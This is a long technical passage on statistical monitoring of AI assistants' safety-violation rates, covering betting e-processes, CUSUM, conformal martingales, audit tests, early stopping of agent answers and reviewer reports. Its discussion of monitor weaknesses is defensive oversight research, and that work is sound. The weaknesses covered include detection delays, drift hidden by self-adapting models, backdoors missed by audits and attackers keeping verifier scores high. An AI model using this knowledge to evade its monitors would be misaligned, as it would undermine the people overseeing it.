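A betting account can take months to detect that an assistant has deteriorated after meeting the standard at first. Its limit on false alarms depends on how the graded data are generated. Both problems get harder if the developer changes the model during monitoring.

### How a good record delays the alarm

Suppose the team in the running example bets on 2% and grades 5,000 conversations while the true violation rate is exactly 1%. On average, the logarithm of its wealth falls by 0.0031 per conversation, or 15.6 in total, which leaves a wealth of about 0.0000002. If the rate then doubles to 2%, the logarithm rises by an average of 0.0039 per conversation. It must recover the lost 15.6 and rise another 3.0 for the wealth to reach 20, which takes roughly 4,750 conversations. An account opened on the day of the change would need about 765. At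 100 conversations a day, the old account takes almost six weeks longer to reach 20.

A longer or better record lengthens the delay. After a year at 1%, the alarm would take almost 30,000 conversations, or about ten months. If the rate had been 0.5% during the first 5,000 conversations, the logarithm would have fallen by 33, and the alarm would take about 9,200 conversations. The 5% limit on false alarms holds throughout, but it does not limit the delay.

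Adaptive bets lose less money during the good period, because the team stakes little while its estimate is close to 1%. But an estimate based on the whole record also reacts slowly to change. With 50 violations in the first 5,000 conversations and 20 in the next 1,000, the adaptive rule described earlier bets on a rate of 1.2%, although the current rate is 2%. The team can instead base its estimate on recent conversations alone, since any stake chosen from past grades is valid. That estimate is noisier, so the team loses money on bets prompted by chance increases in violations.

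### Restarting the evidence

The classical remedy is *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954. The team bets as before, but whenever its wealth is below 1, it tops it up to 1 before the next bet. A good record can then never leave it with a deficit. The *Shiryaev–Roberts* procedure, from the 1960s, instead adds 1 to the wealth before every bet. If L is the factor by which the next grade multiplies the wealth M, the two rules are

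CUSUM: new M = L × max(M, 1)

Shiryaev–Roberts: new M = L × (M + 1).

The added money is not winnings, so Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance of ever reaching 20. A CUSUM that runs forever on an acceptable assistant will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually. The usual guarantee is therefore a long *average run length*, the average number of conversations before a false alarm.

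Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extended both procedures to any hypothesis that an e-process can test. To prove their guarantee, suppose that a new gambler with 1 unit of money arrives before every conversation and copies the bets of everyone already there. The gamblers' combined wealth is the Shiryaev–Roberts total. If the assistant meets the standard, no bet is favourable, so on average the gamblers hold no more than they brought, which is 1 unit per conversation. An alarm that sounds when the total reaches c therefore takes at least c conversations on average. The CUSUM value is the wealth of the richest gambler, which never exceeds the total, so it cannot reach c sooner and the same guarantee holds.

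An *e-detector* is any running measure whose expected value at any stopping time, if nothing has changed, is at most the expected number of observations up to then. The observations need not be independent or have the same distribution. Shin and colleagues applied one to the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points. With a guaranteed average of 1,000 games between false alarms, it detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

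To average at least a year between false alarms, the monitoring team needs a Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of 36,500. The same threshold would be far too strict for CUSUM if the conversations are independent. At a constant rate of 1%, a CUSUM threshold of 20 gives an average of about 6,700 conversations between false alarms, and a threshold of about 95 gives an average of a year.

Shin and colleagues describe a compromise that keeps the 5% lifetime limit, in which the team repeatedly starts new bets whose starting amounts add up to at most 1. For example, it could put 1/2 into a bet that starts on day 1, 1/6 into one that starts on day 2, and 1/(d(d + 1)) into one that starts on day d. A bet that starts on day 51 receives 1/2,652, so it has to multiply its money by about 53,000 to raise an alarm by itself. At a rate of 2%, this takes fewer than 3,000 conversations on average, and the delay grows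 only with the logarithm of the time before the change.

| Method | False alarms at a rate of 1% | Average delay if the rate doubles after 5,000 conversations | Average delay if it doubles after 36,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet, alarm at 20 | at most a 5% chance of ever having one | 4,750 | 29,900 |
| New bet every day, alarm at 20 | at most a 5% chance of ever having one | under 3,000 | under 4,000 |
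| Shiryaev–Roberts, alarm at 36,500 | at least a year apart on average | under 2,900 | under 2,900 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 95 | about a year apart on average | 970 | 970 |

CUSUM is the fastest method here, but reviewers could easily misread its false-alarm rate. If false alarms are a year apart on average, the chance of one in a given year is about 63%. Raising the threshold to about 1,800 would reduce that chance to 5% and lengthen the detection delay to about 1,700 conversations. A yearly limit may suit a deployment with no end date better than a lifetime limit, provided reviewers know that the 5% applies to each year.

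A threshold calibrated for a fixed period also allows too many false alarms when monitoring runs longer. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) set CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts thresholds to give a 5% chance of a false alarm within 5,000 queries. By 20,000 queries, between 19% and 27% of runs had raised a false alarm, compared with 3.6% of runs using a betting account without restarts.

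### Acceptable on average, or unchanged

The alarm account tests a hypothesis about the *conditional mean*: given everything seen so far, the next conversation has at most a 1% chance of being a violation. Other monitors test whether the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. If an assistant's violation rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, its data satisfy the hypothesis about the mean but are not exchangeable. If the conversations are independent and the rate stays at 5%, the data are exchangeable even though the rate is above the 1% limit.

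*Conformal test martingales*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, track the wealth of a bettor who bets that the data are not exchangeable. The monitor scores how unusual each new observation is and ranks that score among the earlier ones. If only two of 99 earlier scores are higher than the new one, the p-value is a random number between 2% and 3%. When the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so nobody can expect to profit by betting on them. A simple bet on small p-values multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p. A p-value of 2.5% multiplies it by 1.475 and one of 90% multiplies it by 0.6, but the average factor is 1 if the data are exchangeable. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, as before.

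This method needs no tolerated rate, and it can use detailed scores, which carry more information than a count of violations. But it may raise an alarm over a change that harms nobody. Dubey and Huo altered the scores of a simulated question-answering system in three ways without changing any of its errors. A conformal martingale raised an alarm in 14%, 96% and 97% of runs for the three changes, whereas an account that bet on the error rate did so in 0.3%. The martingale worked as intended, because the scores had changed, but its alarm was not evidence of harm.

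Conformal martingales also restrict how reviewers may stop. According to Shin and colleagues, the e-value guarantee covers only stopping rules based on the restricted information the martingale uses, not every rule based on the raw data. The 5% limit on the wealth ever reaching 20 still holds. But if a reviewer stops because of something they read in the conversations and reports the current wealth as an e-value, the e-value guarantee may not apply.

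### Dependent data

A conformal martingale can raise alarms in almost every run if the data are not exchangeable for some harmless reason. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Premise Is the Problem* with models that forecast electricity use, traffic, weather and similar quantities 96 steps ahead. An additional program, the adapter, learned from the errors and corrected later forecasts. A conformal martingale monitored the same errors at the 5% level and triggered protective measures when it raised an alarm. All 135 runs on uncorrupted data produced at least one alarm.

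That monitor used a sliding window and restarted its wealth after each alarm, so it did not formally limit false alarms to 5%. Han and colleagues therefore ran a textbook version without the window or restarts on saved errors. It reached its threshold in all 180 runs, although at most nine would be expected to do so if the errors were exchangeable.

One cause is the overlap between forecasts. Each forecast covers 96 future values, and forecasts issued one step apart share 95 of them, so a single surprising value affects 96 consecutive scores. A simulation isolated this effect by comparing overlapping values with fresh random values for each forecast, keeping everything else the same. The textbook monitor reached its threshold in 58 or 59 of 60 runs with overlapping values and in two or three with fresh values, depending on how it broke ties. Scoring only every 96th forecast removes the overlap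 and restores the guarantee, provided the formula for the scores is correct and fixed.

Overlap was only one cause of the alarms. When the researchers removed the adapter and scored the original models' errors, the threshold was still reached in at least 39 of 45 runs. In another simulation, which had no overlap problem, alarms occurred because the adapter was still learning the typical size of its errors, and the scores drifted upwards as its estimate settled. All 11 versions that learned this size with the standard warm-up raised alarms in all 60 runs, while the eight that held it fixed did so in one to three.

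These results do not apply directly to a team that draws conversations at random and grades each one once, because its grades do not overlap and its alarm account does not assume exchangeability. If violations make up at most 1% of each day's traffic, a randomly drawn conversation has at most a 1% chance of being one, even if that day's conversations resemble one another. The study also covers only one adapter and five data series, so it cannot show how often monitors of AI assistants fail in practice.

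The team could still create this problem by counting data more than once. If it bets every day on all the conversations from the past seven days, it counts each violation seven times, which eventually multiplies the wealth by 128 instead of 2. The recorded wealth reaches 20 once the correct wealth has averaged only about 1.5 for a week, which can easily happen by chance. Grading successive messages in one conversation as if they were separate outputs can have a similar effect.

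Random sampling also cannot remove clusters of violations in the traffic. Suppose each day has a one-in-five chance of having a violation rate of 4%, and otherwise the rate is 0.25%. The long-run average is 1%, but the expected wealth of the bet on 2% grows by a factor of 4.3 a day. The 5% limit therefore no longer applies if the developer has promised only a long-run average.

### Adapting to mild shifts

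*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) develops a conformal martingale that adjusts to mild changes in a model's inputs to avoid needless alarms. Its example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults arrive at the hospital, no alarm is needed because the training data include many similar patients. But if the new patients are much older than any in the training data, or a new microbe is especially dangerous to children, the model's predictions may fail.

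WATCH runs two martingales. One uses only the inputs, such as patients' ages, while the main one also uses the true outcomes. When the first detects a change, the main one starts to reweight its reference data to resemble the new inputs. If young adults made up a quarter of the reference patients but are now half of all arrivals, each young reference patient gets a weight of 2 and each older one a weight of 2/3. A new patient's score then counts as unusual only if it is unusual for the current mix of patients.

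The combination of alarms suggests a diagnosis. If only the input martingale raises an alarm, the shift is mild and the adjustment is working. If both do, the new inputs are probably too different for reweighting to help. If only the main martingale does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, which Prinster and colleagues call a *concept shift*.

In a test on photographs, more of the images were brightened at each level of severity, and by larger amounts. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm at the mildest level, when more than half the images were unaltered. WATCH raised one only at the most severe level, when 30% were unaltered.

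In three datasets, WATCH needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect harmful concept shifts, against 537, 603 and 803 for the error-rate test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. An ordinary conformal martingale was equally fast, so the reweighting did not produce this advantage. The detailed scores probably explain much of it. The error-rate test also has to set aside some data and show that errors have become more common, which is harder than showing that something has changed.

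The adjustment can hide a rise in the overall violation rate. Suppose 2.5% of an assistant's medical conversations and 0.2% of all others are violations. If a quarter of the traffic is medical, the overall rate is 0.78%. If the medical share rises to half, the overall rate becomes 1.35%, which exceeds the 1% standard. The rates within each group have not changed, so a monitor that reweights correctly should not raise an alarm. WATCH could help a team find out why an alarm occurred, but the team would still need a separate test of the overall rate.

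The false alarm guarantee of WATCH requires correct weights, but in practice a second model estimates them. The guarantee also requires that new observations not depend on the order of earlier values, though they may depend on which values occurred. The first four versions of the paper omitted this assumption. Prinster and colleagues now give a counterexample to the original theorem with three observations, and report that the correction does not affect their experiments.

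In an independent test, Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, rebuilt WATCH and found that it detected abrupt, strong changes very quickly, with delays of 34 to 51 observations. But it missed three of five subtler changes and raised false alarms in two of five unchanged streams, even at the highest threshold tried. The test was small, and the paper proposes a competing method, which made no errors in the same comparison. Prinster and colleagues used small neural networks on tables and images, and list language models and agents as future work.

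### When the developer replaces the model

The alarm account remains valid after a model update if the tolerated rate stays the same, and the team can carry its wealth over. The hypothesis becomes that every version so far has had a violation rate of at most 1%, so an alarm does not identify which version exceeded that rate. For example, if the wealth is already 14 when the new version is deployed, a single violation may trigger the alarm. A good record from the old version also delays the alarm if the new version is bad, as in the first example of this section.

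A separate account for each version avoids both problems but needs a stricter threshold, because all the versions together must stay within the 5% limit. The team could give version r a share of 1/(r(r + 1)) of the 5%, the same division as for the daily bets. The fifth version's account would then have to reach 600, which takes about 1,700 conversations on average at a rate of 2%. Oda points out that restarts after an alarm also need a share of the 5% for the limit to hold over the whole deployment.

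Replacing a model causes more difficulty if the limit comes from a test of that particular model. Dubey and Huo studied a system that looks up documents and returns a set of possible answers to a question. The system makes an error when the set omits the right answer. The developer uses test questions with known answers to decide how many answers to include, aiming for an error rate of 10%. The same questions give a certified upper limit on the error rate, and the monitor bets that the error rate is above this limit.

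The method keeps one account for the whole deployment and imposes three rules. The developer must choose the new model before drawing fresh test questions for it. Every certification attempt, including discarded ones, uses part of a shared error budget. The model, the limit and the bet must be fixed before the next query arrives. The chance of a false alarm is then at most the sum of the betting and certification budgets, however often the developer changes the system and for whatever reason. Without a shared budget, if 100 independent certificates each had a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 99.4%.

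In one experiment, a smaller language model replaced a larger one. With a cut-off set on fresh test questions, the new system's error rate was 8.9%. With the old model's cut-off, it was 15.4%, against a target of 10%. However, the certified limit was 17.5% because it came from only 100 test questions, so an error rate of 15.4% would not have warranted an alarm. A small pre-release test can therefore set the limit so high that error rates well above the target go unflagged.

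The main test used a small Qwen language model on multiple-choice questions. The monitor raised an alarm in all 210 runs with a harmful shift and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless shift or no shift. But each shift came after only 500 queries, so the account had little time to lose money beforehand. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the monitor would detect a model that deteriorates after performing well for a year.

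The rule about fresh test questions also applies to assistants. If a developer tests ten candidate versions on the same conversations and releases the one with the fewest violations, that version's count is probably lower than it would be on new conversations. A limit based on that count would be too strict and could cause false alarms.

### When a model adapts by itself

A model that learns continuously from its errors may recover before a monitor has collected enough evidence of a problem. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, studied a group of decision trees that updates itself after every labelled example and replaces trees that have become inaccurate. They changed the task so that the error rate jumped by 33 percentage points, and monitored the errors with a CUSUM set to a strict threshold. The CUSUM detected none of 100 such changes, but it detected 49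 when they prevented the model from replacing trees.

Larger changes were sometimes harder to detect because the model adapted to them faster. At a lower threshold, the CUSUM missed 8% of the changes that raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, but 96% of those that raised it by 50. Many of its alarms came after the model had begun to replace its trees.

If the error rate has recovered, reviewers who care only about current performance may accept the absence of an alarm. But users still experienced the errors, and nobody learns that the task has changed. A quick repair by engineers can also prevent an alarm. Suppose the violation rate jumps to 4% for one day before they install a filter. With four violations in 100 conversations, an account that starts the day with a wealth of 1 ends it with 6, which is not enough for an alarm.

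One solution is to monitor a copy of the model that does not adapt. Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change into their forecasting data and applied an e-detector to the errors of both versions. Within 960 steps, the detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs for the unadapted model and in none for the adapting one. It also raised no alarms for the unadapted model when there was no change, but its average run length had no formal guarantee because the errors were dependent.

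A monitoring team could similarly send a random sample of current requests to an earlier version of the assistant and grade its replies. If the old version now commits more violations than it used to, the requests have probably become harder or the grader stricter. This roughly doubles the grading work, and it is less informative for long conversations, because users' later messages respond to the current version's replies.

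## Sequential tests tried on language models

Researchers have built formal tests of whether a language model's behaviour has changed by grading the old and new versions' replies to the same requests. They have also used e-processes to search a model for weak spots and to stop a bad answer while the model is still producing it. None of these applications estimates a running violation rate, so the monitoring team can use their results only in part.

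### Comparing a model with its baseline

A developer can replace the model behind a product without telling anyone. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about such changes, warns that the model named in compliance documents may not be the one that users receive. Outsiders therefore have reason to run their own tests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test for users who can only send prompts and read replies. It checks whether the model's parameters are exactly the same as before. A safety reviewer usually needs a less strict test, because many changes to the parameters are harmless.

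Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test whether behaviour has changed by more than an agreed tolerance. The baseline model and the current model answer the same prompt, and a scoring program rates each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. If b is the baseline's score and c is the current model's, the test multiplies its wealth by

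(1 + f(b) − f(c)) / exp(ε),

where ε is the tolerance and f is a small neural network. The network's output always lies between −½ and ½, so the wealth cannot reach zero. After each batch of prompts, the network trains on all the scores so far to find the bets that would have made the wealth grow fastest. If the current model has become more toxic, the network learns to assign low values to high toxicity scores, and later batches then tend to earn money. The test raises an alarm at a wealth of 20.

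The *neural net distance* between two models is the largest average of f(b) − f(c) that any network of the permitted kind can achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the expected value of 1 + f(b) − f(c) is at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds exp(ε). The expected factor is therefore at most 1, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

In the main experiment, the researchers removed the safety training from three small models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, and saved each model at ten stages of the process. They compared each stage with the original model, with the tolerance set to zero. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the stages closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When they compared a model with itself using different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

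### Choosing the tolerance

Few reviewers have an intuition for a neural net distance, so Richter and colleagues set the tolerance by measuring changes that a reviewer would accept. Changing Llama 3's sampling settings, which control how random its answers are, put it at a distance of 0.0038 from its usual version. They also trained five copies of Llama 3 on tasks unrelated to toxicity. All five became more toxic, and one, trained partly on turning code into text, became more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. At low tolerances, the test detected all five copies in every run of 4,000 prompts. It detected them less often as the tolerance approached their actual distance from the original.

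In two settings where the tolerance should have covered the change, the test raised an alarm in 3 of 24 runs. This could be chance, because a test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise three or more alarms about 12% of the time. (The paper gives 8.6%, which is the probability of exactly three.) The estimated distances could also have been too low, since in some comparisons the estimate kept rising until the researchers had used every available prompt.

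The tolerance in the translation experiment was the difference between Llama 3 with and without worked examples in the prompt. The test then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, and detected a difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. Aya's translations were much better, with an average quality score of 0.30 against 0.17. An alarm therefore means that behaviour has changed, but reviewers have to check the scores to see whether it has become worse.

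Rare violations are harder to test than toxicity scores. If each answer is graded only as a violation or not, most prompts produce two clean answers, which give the network no information. With zero tolerance and the best possible bets, the test would need about 1,800 prompts on average to detect a rise from 1% to 2%, assuming the two models' violations are unrelated. The alarm account, which compares the current model with a fixed 1%, needs fewer than 950.

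A tolerance makes this much worse. For violation grades, the neural net distance is at most the difference between the two violation rates, so a team that accepts a rise of one percentage point would set ε to 0.01. Dividing by exp(0.01) reduces the account's wealth by 1% on every prompt, including those with two clean answers. If the baseline's rate is 1%, the account's wealth tends to shrink unless the current rate exceeds about 4%. The team could avoid this by instead multiplying the wealth by 1 + L(c − b − 0.01), where it chooses the stake L. The expected factor is still at most 1 if the rate has risen by no more than one point, and with a good stake the account would detect a rise from 1% to 3% after roughly 2,300 prompts.

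The test also has limits that remain whichever bet is used. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that it will probably miss a backdoor, which changes behaviour only when a rare trigger appears in the prompt. The test also needs a reliable scoring program, and none yet exists for behaviours such as deception. An alarm applies only to behaviour on the test's fixed prompts, not to behaviour in live traffic.

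### Monitoring without a second model

An outside reviewer may have no access to the old model. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs only a single stream of data and a small calibration set from before any change. Before each new item arrives, the monitor chooses a feature it expects to have become more common. It wins its bet if the new item has more of that feature than the calibration items have on average. The feature can come from a classifier or a language model that proposes it in words.

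On three real datasets, one from a clinical AI scribe, these adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than monitors that used a fixed feature, at the same false alarm level. When the shift was narrow and easy to describe, the monitors that used a language model were the fastest.

This monitor uses the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, so its guarantee concerns the average time to a false alarm. The guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows very large, although sets of 30 items worked well in the experiments. Thirty conversations would be too few for rare violations. If 1% of conversations contain a violation, there is a 74% chance that the calibration set contains none, and a bet on violations can then win but never lose. In that case, with the largest permitted stake and the threshold of 36,500 from the earlier example, a false alarm would typically come after roughly 1,200 conversations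 instead of after a year.

### Audits in which the auditor chooses the cases

All these tests use whatever prompt or item comes next. Many auditors instead choose their cases as they go and stop after perhaps 10 to 50. Zhou and colleagues study such audits in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, using the two opposed accounts mentioned earlier.

The *model's hypothesis* is that every group of inputs above a minimum size has an average score of at least q. In the experiments, the minimum was 5% of all inputs and q was 85% or 83% accuracy. The *auditor's hypothesis* is that, within a search budget of m cases, the auditor will find groups that score below q and choose only such groups from then on.

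To test the model's hypothesis, the auditor names a group before each case and then draws a case from it at random. If the hypothesis is true and q is 85%, the chance of an error is at most 15% in every group, so the auditor can choose groups for any reason. Suppose the auditor bets on an accuracy of 60%. Each error multiplies the wealth by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. If the group's accuracy is 60%, the wealth reaches 20 after 16 to 22 cases on average. The test needs this few cases only because errors are much more common here than violations are in the running example.

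An auditor who starts in the wrong place loses money before finding the weak group. The researchers therefore also tried versions that adjust the bet to the errors seen so far. Other versions spread the initial wealth over many possible starting points, like the daily new bets described earlier.

The auditor's hypothesis is harder to test, because an auditor who has found nothing so far may still find a weak group before the budget runs out. The researchers prove that a test that limits wrongful passes to 5% also has at most a 5% chance of passing even a faultless system before case m. The test therefore starts at case m and bets on correct answers. Even a bet on perfect accuracy gains only a factor of 1/0.85 per correct answer, so it needs 19 in a row to pass the system. With the budget of 40 cases used in the main experiments, an audit cannot end in a pass before case 58, so any verdict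 after about 20 cases is against the system.

Both accounts can use a threshold of 20 without splitting the 5% between them, because the two hypotheses cannot both be true and so at most one account can produce a false verdict.

### What passing an audit implies

A pass shows only that not every group the auditor chose from case m onwards was failing. It implies that the system has no failing group if the auditor's strategy is *asymptotically consistent*, meaning that whenever a failing group exists, the groups the auditor chooses all score below q from some point on. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget m grows without limit.

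Some automatic strategies meet the condition. For example, an auditor can sample at random and fit a statistical model of where the errors are, or use an algorithm that balances exploring new groups against returning to the worst ones. Nobody can verify that a person who follows hunches meets the condition. The proof also applies only to an unlimited budget, so even a consistent strategy gives no firm assurance after 40 cases.

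The experiments used an automatic auditor, which retrained a small model after every case to predict where the next errors would be. One experiment used 448 difficult science questions to simulate a system that was weak in chemistry, with an accuracy of 25–40% in the most severe version. An auditor who knew the weak group in advance could reach a verdict after 15 to 25 cases. The automatic auditor had to find the group first, but it detected the weakness more often than auditors with a sampling plan fixed beforehand. The best version of its test combined adjustable bets with many starting points. When the system had no weak group, none of the methods reported one.

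The other experiment audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. The system's output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The auditor learned to sample most heavily from the categories with low agreement, even though it did not see the category labels.

If auditors write their own cases or have a language model generate them, the cases are not random draws from real traffic. The weak group they reveal may then make up much less than 5% of real traffic, and a pass covers only the simulated traffic.

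### Why hand-picked cases cannot give an average

The cases in such an audit cannot be used to estimate the overall violation rate, because the auditor chooses them. Suppose medical questions make up 5% of the assistant's traffic and 15% of the answers to them are violations, while the rate for all other conversations is 0.26%. The overall rate is then 1%, which is the tolerated rate. An auditor who suspects a problem with medical answers and draws 30 of 40 cases from them will find violations in about 11% of the cases on average, while one who avoids medical questions will find them in 0.26%.

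Grading more cases in the same way would make the figure more precise but still wrong. An e-process does not help either, because it limits false alarms about a stated hypothesis, and in this audit the hypothesis is about groups. A team can correct for uneven sampling if it knows each conversation's probability of selection and none of these probabilities is zero. An auditor who picks cases by judgement cannot supply them.

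The audit is still better for finding the medical problem, since a random sample of 100 conversations a day contains only about five on medicine. Its result might well justify restricting medical answers. But the team should keep the audited cases out of the running count, and reviewers should not read "11% of audited cases" as a violation rate.

### Stopping one answer before it is finished

Sequential tests can also be used within a single answer. Many AI agents solve a task in steps, and another model, called a *verifier*, can score each step as it appears. A developer could stop the agent when the scores look bad, but checking after every step creates the familiar problem of repeated looks.

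*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) tests the hypothesis that an agent's final answer will be correct. After each step, it divides the probability of the scores so far in a failed attempt by their probability in a successful one. This is a likelihood ratio, so it would be an e-process if both probabilities were known. In practice, a simple classifier for each step estimates the ratio from past attempts. For example, if 75% of past attempts succeeded and the classifier gives the current one a 60% chance of failing, the ratio is (0.60/0.40) × (0.75/0.25), or 4.5.

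Errors in the estimated ratio can break the guarantee that comes with a threshold of 20. The researchers therefore calibrate the threshold on a separate set of successful attempts. They record the highest value the ratio reaches in each attempt, then choose a threshold that few of these values exceed. With their settings, a 5% limit on false alarms requires at least 116 successful attempts. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm.

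They tested the method on six sets of mathematical and factual questions. The table gives their results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, with a very lenient limit of 40% on false alarms:

| Method | False alarms | Failed attempts detected |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Verifier score, uncalibrated threshold | 60% | 84% |
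| Estimated ratio, threshold from a form of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |

With a limit of 30%, the e-valuator halted failing attempts at mathematics problems after 5.5 steps on average, while every alternative took at least 6.8.

### A single calibrated threshold

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, came to a different conclusion about the simpler method. Their monitor stops an answer as soon as the verifier's safety score falls below a fixed threshold. An answer triggers an alarm exactly when its lowest score is below the threshold, so they calibrate the monitor on complete answers that people or another model have labelled. With 199 safe answers and a 5% limit on false alarms, one version of the method uses the highest threshold at which no more than nine of those answers would have caused an alarm. This keeps the false alarm rate within the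 limit on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version keeps the rate below the limit for all but a small share of calibration sets.

On mathematics problems, the stricter of the two simple thresholds detected about as many wrong answers as the calibrated e-valuator. Both thresholds typically raised an alarm about halfway through an answer, well before the e-valuator did. On harmful content, the e-valuator detected the most unsafe conversations in a set of attempted attacks on a model, while the simple thresholds did best on a set of single answers. The thresholds were again faster on both sets. The speed comparison slightly favours them because it includes only the bad answers that each method detected, so a monitor that also catches some difficult cases late will have a longer average delay.

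The two papers may disagree because their verifiers differ. For HotpotQA, Sadhuka and colleagues asked a language model to state a probability in words. If it mostly chose a few round numbers, many attempts would have had the same score, and no threshold could have separated them. That would explain why the calibrated threshold produced only 12% false alarms when 40% were allowed. Schirmer and colleagues used verifiers that output exact probabilities, including one trained specifically to spot harm in unfinished text. They also found that every method performs worse with a poor signal. When they replaced the mathematics verifier with the model's own confidence in its words, the share of wrong answers detected fell from over 90% to around 50% at a 30% limit.

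### Why this does not settle the question for long-term monitoring

The simple threshold is calibrated on the lowest score in each complete answer, so the permitted 5% covers every look at an answer from beginning to end. The e-valuator that it matched was also calibrated on complete attempts. The comparison was therefore between two ways of using the verifier's scores that both accounted for repeated looks, and the threshold's success is not evidence that a monitoring team can do without sequential methods.

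For a team that tracks a violation rate over months, the whole record of a deployment is the equivalent of one complete answer. To calibrate a threshold in the same way with a 5% limit, the team would need the complete graded records of at least 19 acceptable deployments, all comparable to the present one. No developer is likely to have these, and the present deployment may have no planned end. The team could instead simulate thousands of records at a violation rate of 1%, but that threshold would hold only for the simulated length and schedule of looks, as with the scheduled plans described earlier.

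One version of the e-valuator used the uncalibrated threshold from Ville's inequality and exceeded its false alarm limit on one model at the 5% and 10% levels, probably because its ratio was estimated. The alarm account does not have this weakness, because the tolerated rate and the team's stake determine exactly how much each grade is worth.

A 5% false alarm rate for single answers also differs from the team's 5%, because it applies to each safe answer rather than to the entire monitoring period. Suppose 1% of answers are unsafe and the threshold catches 90% of them. Out of 10,000 answers, it stops 90 unsafe ones and 495 safe ones, so only 15% of its alarms are correct. It stops 5.9% of all answers, which would be a very poor estimate of the 1% violation rate.

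The calibration also assumes that new answers resemble the labelled ones, and an attacker who learns how to keep the verifier's score high can break that assumption. To check whether the threshold still works, the team could let a small random sample of stopped answers finish out of users' sight, grade them together with a sample of answers that were not stopped, and track from month to month how often answers are wrongly stopped or wrongly allowed through.

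## What a running report to reviewers should contain

Readers of a running report should be able to check its conclusions without having taken part in the monitoring. In the running example, suppose the team has found 12 violations in 500 conversations by the end of day 5. Its report could contain these entries:

| Entry | Report for day 5 |
|---|---|
| System | Assistant, version 1 |
| Metric | Share of conversations that break the written safety standard |
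| Sample | 100 random conversations a day, excluding enterprise customers |
| Grading | Two people grade each conversation and a third settles disagreements. Drawn: 500. Graded: 500. Of the 12 violations, the third grader decided 2. |
| Count | 12 violations in 500 conversations, or 2.4% |
| 95% confidence sequence | 0.94% to 4.9% |
| Alarm account (tests "at most 1%", bets on 2%) | 29, with an alarm at 20 |
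| Safety account (tests "at least 1%", bets on 0.25%) | 0.000002, with a safety claim at 20 |
| Looks | Daily, after grading |
| Who could stop | The developer or the outside evaluator could end monitoring. Only the developer could withdraw the assistant. |
| Changes | None to the model, filters, graders or standard since day 1 |
| Agreed actions | Filter at a wealth of 20, restricted access at 100, withdrawal at 500. Reviewers may pause the assistant at any time if they record the reason. |

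The team would add the result of every look:

| Day | Violations so far | Alarm account | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in 100 | 1.5 | 0.15% to 7.9% |
| 2 | 4 in 200 | 2.2 | 0.36% to 5.9% |
| 3 | 7 in 300 | 6.5 | 0.67% to 5.6% |
| 4 | 9 in 400 | 9.7 | 0.76% to 5.0% |
| 5 | 12 in 500 | 29 | 0.94% to 4.9% |

### Why the report needs these entries

With the raw counts, readers can recalculate the other figures using their own prior or bets. They also need to know how many conversations the team drew but could not grade, because no confidence sequence covers the uncertainty these add. If there had been 20 ungraded conversations in addition to the 500 graded ones, the violation rate in the full sample could be anywhere from 2.3% to 6.2%, depending on how many of the 20 were violations.

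The grading entry shows how much the alarm depends on a few judgements. If the third grader had called one of the two disputed conversations harmless, the alarm account would hold 14, and if the grader had called both harmless, it would hold 7. Rechecking only the 12 violations could remove wrong flags but could not find violations the graders missed, so the team should also recheck a random sample of the clean conversations.

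The team has to choose its test before monitoring starts. In the history, an uncorrected 5% test every day would have raised an alarm on day 3, and the five-look plan described earlier would have raised one on day 4. The alarm account raised one on day 5. A team that could choose among the three afterwards would have the false alarm rate of the uncorrected test, 6.4% over five days.

The report should state who could stop the monitoring, because the e-values allow stopping at any time only if the decision is based on results already in the count. Suppose the developer sees the grades for day 6 before they enter the count, finds five violations and declares that monitoring ended on day 5. The final safety account could then be too favourable, because the developer used results not yet in the count to choose the stopping point. Anyone who sees grades early should therefore not be able to end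 the count before those grades are in it.

The list of changes helps reviewers avoid misleading totals. Suppose the violation rate is 2.4% when the developer installs a filter on day 6, and the next 500 conversations contain one violation, a rate of 0.2%. The combined rate of 1.3% describes neither the old system nor the new one. The team should keep both counts in the report so that reviewers can still see the violations that led to the filter.

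### What reviewers may conclude on day 5

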